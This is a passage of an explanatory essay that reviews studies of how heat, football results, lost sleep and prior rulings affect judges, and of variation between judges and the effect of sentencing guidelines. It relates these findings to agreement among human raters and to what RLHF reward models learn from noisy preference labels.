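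The result passed a long list of checks. It almost vanished when Heyes and Saberian used the weather from the day before or after, or from a distant station, as it should if the heat on the day was the cause. But Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, points out that such placebo tests cannot distinguish a real effect from a chance correlation. If refusals happened to cluster on days with high readings, moving the readings by one day would remove the correlation, just as it would if the effect were real.

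### What the corrections did to the estimate

Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, reproduced the published estimate with the published code, then checked how the dataset had been assembled. The weather readings covered 6am to 4pm in Greenwich time, which in Los Angeles in winter is 10pm the night before to 8am. Seven courts had readings from faraway cities. The court in Arlington, Virginia, for example, had the weather of Arlington, Texas. Using the right hours and places cut the estimated fall from 1.07 points to 0.67.

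The pollution data caused more trouble. Carbon monoxide readings were missing for 2001, so the analysis left out all 47,555 cases completed that year. Readings for fine particles came from stations a median of 73 miles from the courthouse. Spamann restored the missing cases, kept only nearby pollution readings, and used the same weather station for a city throughout each year. The estimate fell to 0.48. Roodman thinks that Spamann's way of filling the gaps could cause bias, but found that removing pollution from the model made little difference.

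Heyes and Saberian had counted as denials the 20% of cases that applicants withdrew and the 7% that they abandoned. When Spamann kept only the cases that a judge had granted or denied, the estimated fall was 0.39 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.12 to a rise of 0.34. Removing the withdrawn and abandoned cases thus made the estimated fall smaller. A real effect should have become larger, because heat cannot sway a judge in a case that the judge never decides, and including such cases should have diluted the effect.

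Heyes and Saberian also mistook the date the court completed each case for the date of the hearing. In 40% of the cases that judges decided, completion came after the last hearing. Some of the delay is paperwork, but a judge can also reserve a decision and choose when to write it. Spamann suggested to Roodman how this could produce a false heat effect. Judges who hate to refuse asylum to a person's face may write their refusals later. If they do so when it is too hot to go out, more refusals will be dated to hot days even though the heat changed none of them. Nobody has shown that this happened, but using hearing dates avoids the problem because courts set them long in advance.

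Spamann then used government records for 1990 to 2019, which included hearing dates. Across 606,754 decisions, a temperature increase of 10°F was associated with a rise of 0.30 percentage points in the chance of asylum. His most cautious interval ran from −0.01 to 0.82, so he did not conclude that warmth makes judges generous, but the interval does rule out a fall close to the one originally reported. In a separate set of 471,897 sentencing decisions by federal judges, the same increase was associated with a change of 0.12 percentage points in the chance of prison, also indistinguishable from zero.

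These models test for a steady rise or fall with temperature. If judges were harsher on both very hot and very cold days, the two effects could cancel out, so Spamann's results are weaker evidence against that pattern.

### The reply and an outside verdict

Heyes and Saberian replied in the same journal in October 2022. They accepted the corrections to the hours, places and withdrawn cases, and conceded that the result did not extend to other decades. They did not respond to the point about dates. They described their main results as "qualitatively unchanged", but this depended on their new decision to leave out applicants from China, who made up a quarter of the decided cases. The same data and code gave an estimated fall of 0.97 points without these applicants, which is close to the original estimate, and 0.37 points with them, with a standard error of 0.38.

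Heyes and Saberian's reason was a special rule for people fleeing coercive population control, which in practice meant China's one-child policy. Congress had capped grants under this rule at 1,000 a year, and they argued that judges decided the claims by different criteria and on clearer evidence. Roodman takes this to mean that judges had less discretion, so their mood had less chance to affect their decisions.

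Roodman found no sign that judges had little discretion in the Chinese cases. One judge never granted asylum to a Chinese applicant, another did so 90% of the time, and others were spread across the range in between. If judges had little discretion, temperature should also have had no effect on these cases. But when Roodman ran the original model on the Chinese applicants alone, heat appeared to help them strongly. If heat affects decisions by making judges irritable, it is unclear why it would harm one group and help another. Chance could easily produce this pattern, because splitting a sample with almost no overall effect will often give a positive estimate for one part and a negative estimate for the other.

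Roodman also tested the original paper's finding that heat lowered the chance of parole in California. After the authors' corrections, the fall in 2012–15 was 3.6 points per 10°F. When Roodman obtained the records for 2016–19 and applied the same model, the fall was 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8.

He concluded that readers who believed in the effect because of the original paper should stop believing in it. The only explanation he could find for all the results together was what he calls filtration, meaning that people had selected results for being striking at some point between the first analysis and publication, whether or not they meant to.

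Some other studies did find effects of heat. Roodman lists a Texas study by Behrer and Bolotnyy (2024), which found that judges dismissed fewer cases and gave longer sentences and higher fines on days above 90°F. Craigie, Taraz and Zapryanova (2023) found more convictions on hotter days in India. Evans and Siminski (2021) found essentially no effect in New South Wales. Nobody has examined the Texas and Indian studies as closely as Spamann did the asylum study, so they leave open the possibility that heat matters in some courts, such as those without air conditioning, where the judge would feel it. They do not make the asylum result credible.

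### The Monday after the clocks change

When the clocks go forward in spring, the night from Saturday to Sunday is an hour shorter. In *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers*, Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017) used this as a natural experiment on American federal judges. They compared sentences given on the following Monday with those given on the Mondays just before and after it, from 1992 to 2003. According to Spamann's *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?* (2018), they estimated that sentences on the "sleepy" Monday were about 5% longer, and that a difference this large would arise by chance only 0.5% of the time.

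That probability looks optimistic, because twelve years contain only twelve such Mondays, however many people the judges sentenced on each. If two or three of those Mondays happened to include unusually many serious cases, and the recorded facts did not fully describe how serious they were, the average could shift even if lack of sleep had no effect.

In a 2017 draft of his comment, Spamann wrote that a second measure of harshness gave the opposite result, and that the finding on the first measure was statistically significant only because of a transformed variable and a restricted sample. He considered both choices unsound and said the article had not made them clear. When he re-analysed the same years with better methods, he found no significant effect. Lack of sleep may still affect judges, but the original study is weak evidence that it does.

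### After the home team loses

Football results make a better natural experiment than when a judge finishes a case, because judges can't affect the score. In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, Eren and Mocan (2018) studied the sentences that 209 judges in Louisiana gave 9,234 first-time young offenders between 1996 and 2012. They looked at the results of Louisiana State University (LSU), whose home games drew about 92,500 people, and used bookmakers' predictions to separate disappointing losses from those that fans had expected. They called a defeat an upset loss if bookmakers had predicted that LSU would win by at least four points.

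In the week after an upset loss, sentences were 32 days longer on average, about 6% more than the usual 514 days. Judges tend to choose sentences in steps of half a year, so this could mean that about one young person in six received an extra six months. Close defeats and surprise wins had no clear effect. Judges were no more likely to choose custody over probation after an upset loss.

Several details support the idea that the judges themselves were upset by the losses. Judges with a bachelor's degree from LSU added 72 days to sentences after an upset loss, compared with 11 for other judges. Upsets involving other prominent teams made no difference, and neither did the LSU game after the sentence. Black defendants received 43 extra days and white defendants 5, although that difference was significant only at the 10% level.

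The study's weakness is that the 781 sentences handed down after upset losses come from only 14 LSU games, so they all depend on what happened in those 14 weeks. Eren and Mocan report that their result holds when they treat each week as one group, but standard methods often understate the uncertainty when so few groups include an upset loss. The records also leave out young people whom the judge found not guilty. If disappointed judges convict more readily, the cases sentenced after a defeat would differ somewhat from those sentenced in other weeks.

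Chen and Loecher (2025), in *Mood and the malleability of moral reasoning*, report a similar effect in a much larger dataset of 1.5 million asylum and federal sentencing decisions spanning three decades. Immigration judges granted asylum 1.4 percentage points more often on the day after their city's National Football League team won than on the day after it lost, and federal judges imposed prison sentences 0.6 percentage points less often.

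Most of the 1.5 million decisions did not follow a football game, so they can't be used to estimate football's effect. The football estimate for asylum in Chen and Loecher's 2019 draft uses about 22,000 decisions, all made on Mondays. A difference of 1.4 percentage points between the half that followed wins and the half that followed losses is about 150 grants. The estimate was 1.9 points when controlling only for the judge's usual leniency, and fell to 1.3 points, significant only at the 10% level, with all the controls.

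Chen and Loecher's draft avoids the dating mistake in the temperature study by keeping only asylum cases that a judge completed on the day of a hearing. They found almost no effect on the Friday before a game or the Tuesday after it. The Tuesday result fits poorly with the Louisiana study, where the effect lasted all week and was no stronger on Mondays. But upset losses stood out in both studies, and they lowered asylum grants by 2.5 points.

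Nearly all of the asylum effect came from applicants without a lawyer. Their chances were 2.7 points better after a win, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.6 for applicants with one. Chen and Loecher suggest that a lawyer makes the judge pay closer attention to the case. That is plausible, and it would matter for raters, who usually judge alone and quickly. But only 2,224 decisions involved applicants without a lawyer.

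The published paper also says that the effect on federal judges appears only among those born in the state where they now live, who are more likely to be fans. The 2019 figures do not establish such a difference. After an upset loss, the chance of prison rose by 2.0 points for judges born in the state and by 1.1 points for the others, each with a standard error of 0.8. The first figure is statistically significant and the second is not, but the gap between them is 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

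### When the last ruling affects the next

According to Eren and Mocan's summary, a 2016 study by Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue reported that judges, loan officers and baseball umpires were less likely to decide one way if their previous decision had gone that way, for reasons unrelated to the merits. The suggested cause is the gambler's fallacy, which leads people to underestimate how often streaks occur by chance, so a judge who has just seen three deserving applicants in a row may start to doubt the fourth.

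In the Israeli parole data, by contrast, grants tended to follow grants, perhaps because similar cases came before a judge together. Such grouping would hide a tendency to reverse the previous decision, so the finding of reversals is partly protected from the case-mix objection that badly weakened the meal-break study. A quota is a more serious rival explanation because it could produce the same reversals.

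Tests for the influence of the previous case can also show a reversal that doesn't exist. Suppose a judge grants exactly five of ten requests, in random order. After any grant, four of the other nine rulings are grants, so the chance that the next one is a grant is 44%. After a refusal it is 56%. The judge seems 11 points less likely to grant a request after a grant than after a refusal, even though the order is random. The same bias arises when a statistical model estimates each judge's usual leniency from the rulings it is testing. With 1,000 rulings per judge the false reversal shrinks to 0.1 points, but with a few dozen it can be larger than the effect researchers are looking for. Measuring the judge's leniency on other days avoids the problem.

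A rater could fall into the same habit and, after picking the left-hand answer four times in a row, feel that the right-hand one is due. This dislike of streaks does not cancel out in a choice between two answers, unlike the general harshness that heat, football or lost sleep might cause.

### Small effects and selected results

The table gives the main estimates. Where researchers measured the length of a sentence, a figure in percentage points is not possible.

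| Influence | Sample | Effect in percentage points | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, asylum (Heyes and Saberian) | 206,924 cases, 2000–04 | −1.1 per 10°F | Failed; −0.4 and not significant after corrections |
| Heat, asylum (Spamann) | 606,754 decisions, 1990–2019 | +0.3 per 10°F | Probably no effect |
| Heat, federal prison sentences (Spamann) | 471,897 decisions, 1992–2003 | +0.1 per 10°F | No effect found |
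| Lost sleep, federal sentences (Cho, Barnes and Guanara) | 12 spring clock changes | None; sentences 5% longer | Failed on re-analysis |
| Football, juvenile sentences (Eren and Mocan) | 9,234 cases, 14 upset losses | −0.3 for custody, not significant; sentences 6% longer | Possible, but few games |
| Football, asylum (Chen and Loecher) | About 22,000 Monday decisions | +1.4 after a win | Possible, but weak with full controls |
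| Football, federal prison sentences (Chen and Loecher) | About 57,000 decisions after games | −0.6 after a win | Uncertain; missing from an earlier draft |
| Previous decision (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue) | Judges, loan officers and umpires | No single figure for the three settings | Plausible; quotas and faulty baselines can imitate it |

The influences that still appear in larger samples have average effects of one or two percentage points, and most claims of larger effects come from small subgroups or a handful of events. The amount of evidence depends mainly on how often the influence itself occurred, rather than on the number of decisions. It occurred 14 times in the Louisiana study and 12 times in the sleep study. Similarly, a million preference labels collected over six weeks cover only six Mondays, so they provide little evidence about whether raters judge differently on Mondays.

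The errors in the temperature study are puzzling because careless measurement usually makes a real effect look smaller. Matching a court to the wrong city, for example, should make heat look less important. Roodman's account of incentives suggests an explanation. Researchers look for mistakes in the data when a result is disappointing but have a reason to stop looking when it is exciting, so the errors that remain in published work tend to be ones that strengthened the results.

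Simple checks would have caught some of these errors. Chen and Loecher noticed in their 2019 draft that the average grant rate was 16% in the temperature data, compared with 39% in their own. A gap that large suggests that someone counted the wrong things as refusals. Analysts can make the same mistakes with annotation logs, where timestamps can be in Greenwich time and skipped items can look like rejections.

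The choice of what to test is harder to check. The temperature model contained six weather variables and three pollutants. In related studies of stock prices and baseball umpires, Heyes, Saberian and their colleagues had presented pollution as the cause and treated the weather as background. If none of nine independent variables matters, there is a 37% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. This cannot fully explain the temperature result, since the original estimate was almost four standard errors from zero, but it shows how much freedom researchers have to find a significant effect without doing anything that would be called cheating.

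The football study also changed between drafts. Chen's 2016 draft of *Mood and the Malleability of Moral Reasoning* reported no comparable effect in the federal district courts, but later versions report one. Better data or methods could explain the change. Still, a reader who sees only the final paper would take the federal result as independent confirmation of the asylum result, without knowing that Chen had earlier looked for the effect and not found it.

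Journals also select which results to publish. The Australian study that found no effect of heat appeared in a journal called *Series of Unsurprising Results in Economics*. This selection can also favor critics. Roodman thinks Spamann's comment was probably published largely because it found no effect, since a comment that confirms the original paper is dull. That is a reason to read the critics' data as closely as everyone else's. Roodman did so and reproduced all but one of the published estimates he checked. The exception was Spamann's estimate for 1990–2019 without Chinese applicants, which came out at 0.32 instead of 0.29.

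Even if every surviving effect is real, each is small compared with the differences between judges. Spamann estimates that, after adjusting for the recorded facts of the cases, the gap between immigration judges at the 25th and 75th percentiles of leniency is more than 20 percentage points.

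## How far judges and raters differ on the same case

A gap of 20 percentage points between strict and lenient immigration judges is far larger than any effect of heat or football on rulings. But a raw gap between two judges may reflect differences in their cases. To rule this out, researchers either give many judges the same files or compare judges' averages in courts that assign real cases at random.

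### The same files for every judge

For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont chose sentences based on presentence reports, without meeting the defendants. A presentence report is a probation officer's file on the crime and the offender. The judges received five reports a week for six weeks in the spring of 1974. Twenty of the reports came from real and fairly ordinary cases, with names and places changed.

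In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine, with a median of 10 years and a $50,000 fine. At least six judges gave 15 years or more and at least six gave 5 years or less, so a few outliers can't explain the spread. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison at all. Judges with more than five years on the bench agreed with each other no more than newer judges did. Judges in one district also disagreed widely, even though they regularly discussed their sentences with two colleagues.

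To test whether judges disagreed because some were harsh and others soft, Partridge and Eldridge ranked fifty judges from 1 (most severe) to 50 (most lenient) in each of 13 cases. Only three judges were consistently at one end. The average ranks of 29 judges fell within three places of the middle, yet 26 of those 29 were among the ten most severe in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another.

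Judges may take less care when nobody will serve the sentence. Partridge and Eldridge thought this might exaggerate the disagreement, though probably not by much, since the spread was similar in the kinds of case that judges knew best. A more damaging objection is that much of the apparent difference came from judges' assumptions about parole, according to a re-analysis cited in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999). Offenders could typically apply for release after a third of the term, so if two judges both wanted someone to serve four years, one might write down four and the other twelve.

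Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, avoided this problem by asking judges how long the offender should actually serve. Interviewers visited 264 federal judges across the country in 1979 and showed them 16 invented cases. Each case consisted of seven facts, including the offence (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age and record, and the amount of money. The average prison term was seven years. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein report in their book *Noise* (2021) that two randomly chosen judges in this survey differed by 3.8 years on average on the same case.

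Differences between cases accounted for 45% of the variance in the prison terms set by the 208 judges in the main analysis. Another 21% came from some judges being harsher overall than others. The remaining 34% came mostly from judges reacting differently to particular cases. Based on the published sums of squares, the standard deviation was about 2.7 years for general harshness and 3.4 years for the remainder. Judges disagreed most about how much worse a robbery is than a fraud, then about how much a criminal record should count.

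With only seven facts to go on, judges may have imagined different offenders. Clancy and colleagues respond that other research found judges rarely use more than about five factors, but they still treat their figures as a rough indication of disagreement, not a measure of disparity in real sentences.

### Real cases, assigned at random

Many American federal courts assign cases to judges at random. Clerks have drawn names from shuffled cards or a spinning drum, and many courts now use software. Over enough cases, each judge in a courthouse should therefore receive the same mix of defendants. If one judge's average sentence is still longer, the difference is due to the judge.

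Anderson and colleagues used random case assignment to measure disparity between judges before and after the federal sentencing guidelines took effect in November 1987. To find the offices where assignment was random, they checked whether the judges in each office received similar shares of drug, violent, fraud and other cases. They excluded 23 offices that failed this test, although only four of those were known to assign cases in some other way. The final sample contained 77,201 cases from 26 offices.

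Even when cases are assigned at random, two judges who would treat every defendant identically will have different average sentences, because one happens to get more serious cases. In the 1986–87 data, the raw gap between two judges in the same office was about 31% of the average sentence. When the researchers randomly assigned the office's actual sentences to simulated judges with no real differences, a gap of about 24% remained. Using a statistical model that allowed for luck, they estimated the true gap at 17%, or 4.9 months. Subtracting 24% from 31% would give too small an answer, because chance and real differences combine as squares. Similarly, if a company ranks its raters after fifty labels each, much of the ranking may be luck.

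A more recent test of random assignment is less informative than it looks. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, examined civil cases from all 94 federal district courts, going back to 1880. They sorted 112,312 cases into 18,355 groups by judge, decade and type of case, and found a departure from random assignment in only 0.7% of the groups. But the groups averaged about six cases each, and a test on six cases will miss all but the crudest manipulation.

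Mahari and Lera also found that 38% of judges had a plaintiff win rate significantly different from the overall rate of 25%, when chance alone would produce about 10%. They acknowledge that place and date explain part of this. Courts assign cases at random only among the judges available in one place at one time, so random assignment does not ensure that a judge in Texas in 1950 had the same kind of cases as a judge in Boston in 2010. Likewise, comparing raters' averages is fair only if the raters drew from the same pool of answer pairs in the same period.

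The main weakness of this design is that each defendant is sentenced only once, so researchers can compare only judges' averages. A judge who gives six months more than colleagues for fraud and six months less for drug offences can still have a typical average. Most of the disagreement Partridge and Eldridge found was of this kind. The 17% gap therefore measures differences in general harshness, and is probably well below the total disagreement about any one defendant.

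### Severity, personal pattern and occasion

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide disagreement about the same case into three parts. Severity, which they call level noise, is how harsh or lenient a judge is in general. A stable pattern is a judge's lasting reaction to certain cases, such as a particular dislike of fraud. Occasion noise is the part that would change if the same judge saw the same case on another day.

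The table shows invented sentences, in months. Three judges each sentence the same three cases twice, some months apart, and do not recognise the cases the second time.

| | Fraud | Robbery | Drugs | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 30, then 36 | 60, then 54 | 36, then 36 | 42 |
| Judge B | 18, then 18 | 48, then 54 | 42, then 36 | 36 |
| Judge C | 24, then 18 | 36, then 36 | 30, then 36 | 30 |
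| Average | 24 | 48 | 36 | 36 |

The calculation starts with the first round alone:

1. **Total disagreement.** Take the distance of each sentence from the average for that case, square it, and average the nine results. This gives 48.
2. **Severity.** The judges' averages are 6 months above, equal to, and 6 months below the overall average of 36. The mean of the squares is 24.
3. **What is left.** Judge A is 6 months harsher than average, so one would expect 54 months for the robbery. The actual sentence was 60, which leaves 6 unexplained. Across all nine sentences, three leave nothing and six leave 6 months in one direction or the other. The mean of the squares is again 24.

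The calculation can't go further when each judge sentences each case only once. Judge A's extra 6 months for robbery could come from a lasting view of the crime or from a bad morning, and there is no way to tell which from the first round.

The second round lets us separate stable pattern from occasion variance. Judge A gave 6 months more than expected for the robbery in the first round, but now gives the expected 54. Judge B gives 18 months for fraud both times, 6 less than expected, which looks like a settled view. Six of the nine sentences changed by 6 months, so the mean squared change is 24. Both the first and the second sentence contribute to each change, so the occasion variance of a single sentence is half of that, or 12. The unexplained variance was also 24, so the remaining 12 is stable pattern.

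The total variance is 24 (severity) + 12 (stable pattern) + 12 (occasion) = 48. The standard deviations of the three parts are about 4.9, 3.5 and 3.5 months, and the total variance gives a standard deviation of about 6.9 months. An analysis of real data would need many more judges and cases, and some allowance for chance, but the arithmetic is the same.

Neither survey of judges gave a judge the same case twice. Partridge and Eldridge defined disparity to exclude a judge's moods, and Clancy and colleagues set the question aside, noting that their results probably understate the full disparity for that reason. Their 34% still includes occasion noise, because it reflects judges' moods during the interview as well as their settled opinions. Some of it does seem to reflect settled opinions, since judges who were unusually hard on robbery tended to be so in several robbery cases. But each judge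 gave all 16 sentences in a single interview of about an hour and a half, so a passing mood could have affected several of them.

### What the guidelines reduced

Congress ordered the federal guidelines in 1984 so that similar offenders would receive similar sentences. Their core is a grid of 258 boxes, arranged by the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record. Each box gives a range of sentences, with the maximum about 25% above the minimum. A judge could sentence outside the range only if the case was unusual or if the prosecutor asked for a reduction because the defendant had helped convict others.

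According to Anderson and colleagues, the expected gap between two judges' average sentences fell from 17% in 1986–87 to 11% in 1988–93. The gap fell proportionally less in months, from 4.9 to 3.9, because sentences had become longer. The federal sentencing guidelines may not explain the whole decline, because the gap had already shrunk by about 4 percentage points in the two years before they took effect, and Congress was introducing mandatory minimum sentences in the same period.

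Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, cites another study in which the judge's identity accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% in 1994–95. These small percentages are compatible with a 17% gap between judges because individual sentences vary so much. Sentences in Anderson's data ranged from nothing to 45 years, with a standard deviation of 57 months in 1986–87. A five-month difference between judges explains less than 1% of that variance, but it still matters to the person serving the extra time. Auditors should be wary of the same statistic in preference data, where widely varied prompts can make a real difference between raters look negligible.

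The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005) and gave judges still more freedom in two 2007 rulings. Yang linked more than 600,000 defendants to their judges and again relied on random assignment. A defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average received 2.6 extra months before *Booker* and 5.3 extra months after the 2007 rulings. If judges' averages follow a bell curve, the expected gap between two randomly chosen judges rose from about 3 months to about 6. Yang's 2014 article, which has almost the same title, uses data on almost 400,000 defendants and also reports that disparities doubled.

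According to Yang's published article, prosecutors seem to have chosen when to bring charges with a mandatory minimum partly according to which judge had the case. Random assignment therefore measures the effect of being sent to a certain judge, including how lawyers respond to that judge, and not only what the judge would do with an identical file. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity (2013)* makes the related criticism that studies of race that hold the recommended sentence constant leave out any unfairness in the charging and plea bargaining that produced the recommendation.

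The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compares judges in 30 cities with their own city's average and reports that differences among judges kept growing after *Booker*, but more slowly after 2011. According to Law360, the range between judges and the standard deviation both rose in most of the cities, though Oklahoma City's judges moved closer together. Philadelphia had the widest spread, at 63.8%. VICE News, in *Federal judges are giving out shorter sentences in 30 cities*, attributes much of that spread to judges who were far more lenient than the city's average. The comparison doesn't show whether those judges' sentences were wrong, because the average itself may be wrong.

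### What the guidelines cost

A rule that everyone follows removes disagreement even if the rule is bad. The standard example is the federal sentencing rules for cocaine, which counted one gram of crack as much as 100 grams of powder. Anderson and colleagues point out that this isn't disparity by their definition, because it doesn't depend on who the judge is. Their measure of disparity would have been zero if every judge had applied the ratio perfectly. Congress reduced the ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010, after years of criticism that it was unjust.

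Making judges more consistent can increase their overall error. Suppose the right sentence for an offence is 24 months, and judges' sentences average 24 months with a standard deviation of 6. The mean squared error is 36. A rule that made every judge impose 34 months would eliminate the scatter but raise the mean squared error to 100.

An evaluation that takes the rule as its standard can't detect this. In 1991 the Sentencing Commission compared cases from before and after the guidelines, using the guidelines' own criteria to decide which cases were similar, and found less disparity under the guidelines. Anderson and colleagues object that this only confirmed that judges followed the guidelines more often once they had to. Likewise, testing whether raters follow a labelling rubric can't show whether the rubric is any good.

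In *Booker Rules*, Baron-Evans and Stith (2012) argue that the mandatory system also suppressed reasoned departures, where a judge could explain why the usual sentence was wrong. Stith had helped measure the fall in disparity. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of district judges thought the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the mandatory one. Judges have an interest in their own discretion, so the survey is weak evidence about which system is fairer.

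### How often raters agree

Developers usually measure agreement as the share of answer pairs on which two raters choose the same answer. Raters who tossed coins would agree half the time, so 75% is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Professionals disagree even when they judge work in their own field. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI recruited experienced people from 44 occupations, who compared finished pieces of work, such as legal briefs and nursing plans, without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. OpenAI used these comparisons to evaluate models, not to train them, but the experts' task was much the same as a rater's.

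The early RLHF papers reported similar figures. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) that researchers agreed with one another on which of two summaries was better 73% of the time, and that hired raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported 73% agreement among the raters who supplied the training data and 77% among a separate group of raters. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who deliberately gave crowdworkers little instruction, reported in 2022 that the crowdworkers and the company's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

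These projects' agreement percentages are not directly comparable. Agreement is higher when one answer is plainly better than when two good models answer the same easy question. It also depends on how the analyst treats ties. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the MT-Bench test in 2023, reported 81% agreement between people when they left ties out and 63% when they included them. Some projects also filter their ratings. For the preference ratings in HelpSteer2, Nvidia kept the three most similar ratings of each pair and dropped pairs on which even those were far apart. Any agreement rate calculated after such a step overstates how often the raters agreed.

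Severity, the part of judges' disagreement that gets the most attention, cancels out when a rater compares two answers. But in the survey by Clancy and colleagues, severity made up only about 40% of the disagreement between judges on prison terms. The rest was pattern and occasion, which can both affect a choice between two answers. The proportions may be different for raters, but there is no reason to expect pattern and occasion to be small.

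### Error or a difference in values

Suppose that 80 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. Two raters picked at random will agree about 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). At least three quite different situations would produce these numbers:

- All 100 raters think A is better, but each of them slips one time in five.
- Nobody slips, but 20 raters care more about tact than completeness, and B is the more tactful answer.
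- Twenty raters have stopped reading and choose whichever answer is longer, which here is B.

The agreement rate is the same whether a majority vote is correcting slips, overruling a minority's values or outvoting raters who have a bad habit, so we can't use it to tell which is happening.

Showing raters the same pair again would help detect random slips, since raters who err at random one time in five would change their answer about 32% of the time. Raters who value tact would choose B again, but so would raters who always pick the longer answer. To tell these two groups apart, an auditor has to change something that shouldn't matter, for instance by padding answer A until it is longer than B.

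High agreement among raters is not reliable evidence of quality. If 100 raters always picked the longer answer, they would agree perfectly, but their labels would record only which answer was longer. If a vendor dismisses raters for disagreeing with their colleagues, agreement will rise whether those raters were careless or had unusual values.

Clancy and colleagues asked judges what they meant each sentence to achieve. In most of the 16 cases, no single aim had a majority. Some judges wanted to deter other people, some to reform the offender, and some to keep the offender locked up. In about half of the cases, judges with this last aim gave significantly longer terms. So at least some of what looks like noise in sentencing may be disagreement about what prison is for. But the judges named their aims only after they had chosen the sentence, and some may have picked an aim that fitted it,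 as raters can when asked to justify a choice they have already made.

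## Which influences on raters a reward model can learn

A reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the answers, so it can learn an influence on raters only if that influence shifts the average label in a way that is predictable from the text. For example, it can learn a tired rater's preference for long answers, but not a bad mood that makes a rater harsher on everything. Careless slips and shared bad habits therefore affect the model differently, even when they produce the same agreement rate among raters.

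### What the reward model averages over

Suppose fresh raters choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time, tired raters choose it 60% of the time, and each group supplies half of the labels. The reward model's input doesn't show which group a label came from, so training fits its prediction to the overall share, 70%. The model therefore scores A 0.85 points above B, while the fresh raters' choices imply a lead of 1.39 and the tired raters' a lead of 0.41.

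*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was, which instructions they had, and even the day of the week. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the chance that an answer beats another one picked at random.

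This average gives every vote equal weight, however much is at stake in it. In one of their examples, a college-admissions chatbot asks users whether they want information about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of the users are well off and prefer other content, so the reward model learns to score the information low, although it matters a great deal to the poorer minority. Likewise, the effect of an extraneous influence depends on how many labels it changes, not on how strongly the raters feel.

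The averaging shows up in real data. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset combines labels from raters who looked for the more helpful answer with labels from raters who looked for the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of these prompts, and one trained only on the helpfulness labels did so for 52.4%. The model trained on both sets was in between, at 25.1%.

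In practice most pairs get only a few labels, so the reward model has to generalise from features that many pairs share. A preference for longer answers appears in every pair whose answers differ in length, so the model can learn it from thousands of examples. An influence that favours the long answer in one pair and the short one in the next, with no pattern in the texts, gives the model nothing general to learn. The model may memorise some of the odd labels, but they are of little use for scoring a new answer.

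### Harsh raters

A rater's general harshness cancels out when that rater compares two answers, but not when a different rater scores each answer. Suppose answer A deserves 4 out of 5 and answer B deserves 3. If a rater who usually marks 1.5 points too low scores A, and an accurate rater scores B, A gets 2.5 and ranks below B.

Whether a reward model learns raters' harshness depends on which answers the harsh raters score. If the developer assigns answers to raters at random, harshness adds noise that shrinks as scores accumulate. If a harsh team scores all the answers from one language model, the reward model can learn to mark down that model's style. If the harsh team scores every answer to certain prompts, it does little harm, because the last stage of training compares answers to the same prompt, and a constant deduction doesn't change how they compare.

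Trained human raters may not differ much in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that two who scored student essays differed by about 1% of the scale, whereas the AI judges spanned 26% of the scale on one set of essays. Severity is therefore a bigger concern for developers who collect single scores from a mix of AI judges.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) argues that asking raters to compare answers magnifies small and often unimportant differences in tone or style. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked the same raters to score each of two answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale and then choose between them. When both answers had the same helpfulness score, the raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that comparison captures finer judgments. Some of these preferences could also reflect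 a reliance on style, which a reward model can learn.

Harshness may also affect which pairs stay in the dataset. Raters in that project could reject both answers as invalid, and the researchers excluded those judgments. A harsh rater would presumably reject both more often, removing more of the difficult prompts without changing which answer wins.

### Random slips

If raters record the wrong choice one time in ten, whichever answer they meant to choose, a true share of p for answer A becomes:

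recorded share = 0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p)

| True share for A | Recorded share | True lead | Learned lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 74% | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| 95% | 86% | 2.94 | 1.82 |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

All the leads shrink, and the large ones shrink most, because no answer can win more than 90% of the recorded labels. The answers keep their order because the same formula applies to every answer's average chance of winning.

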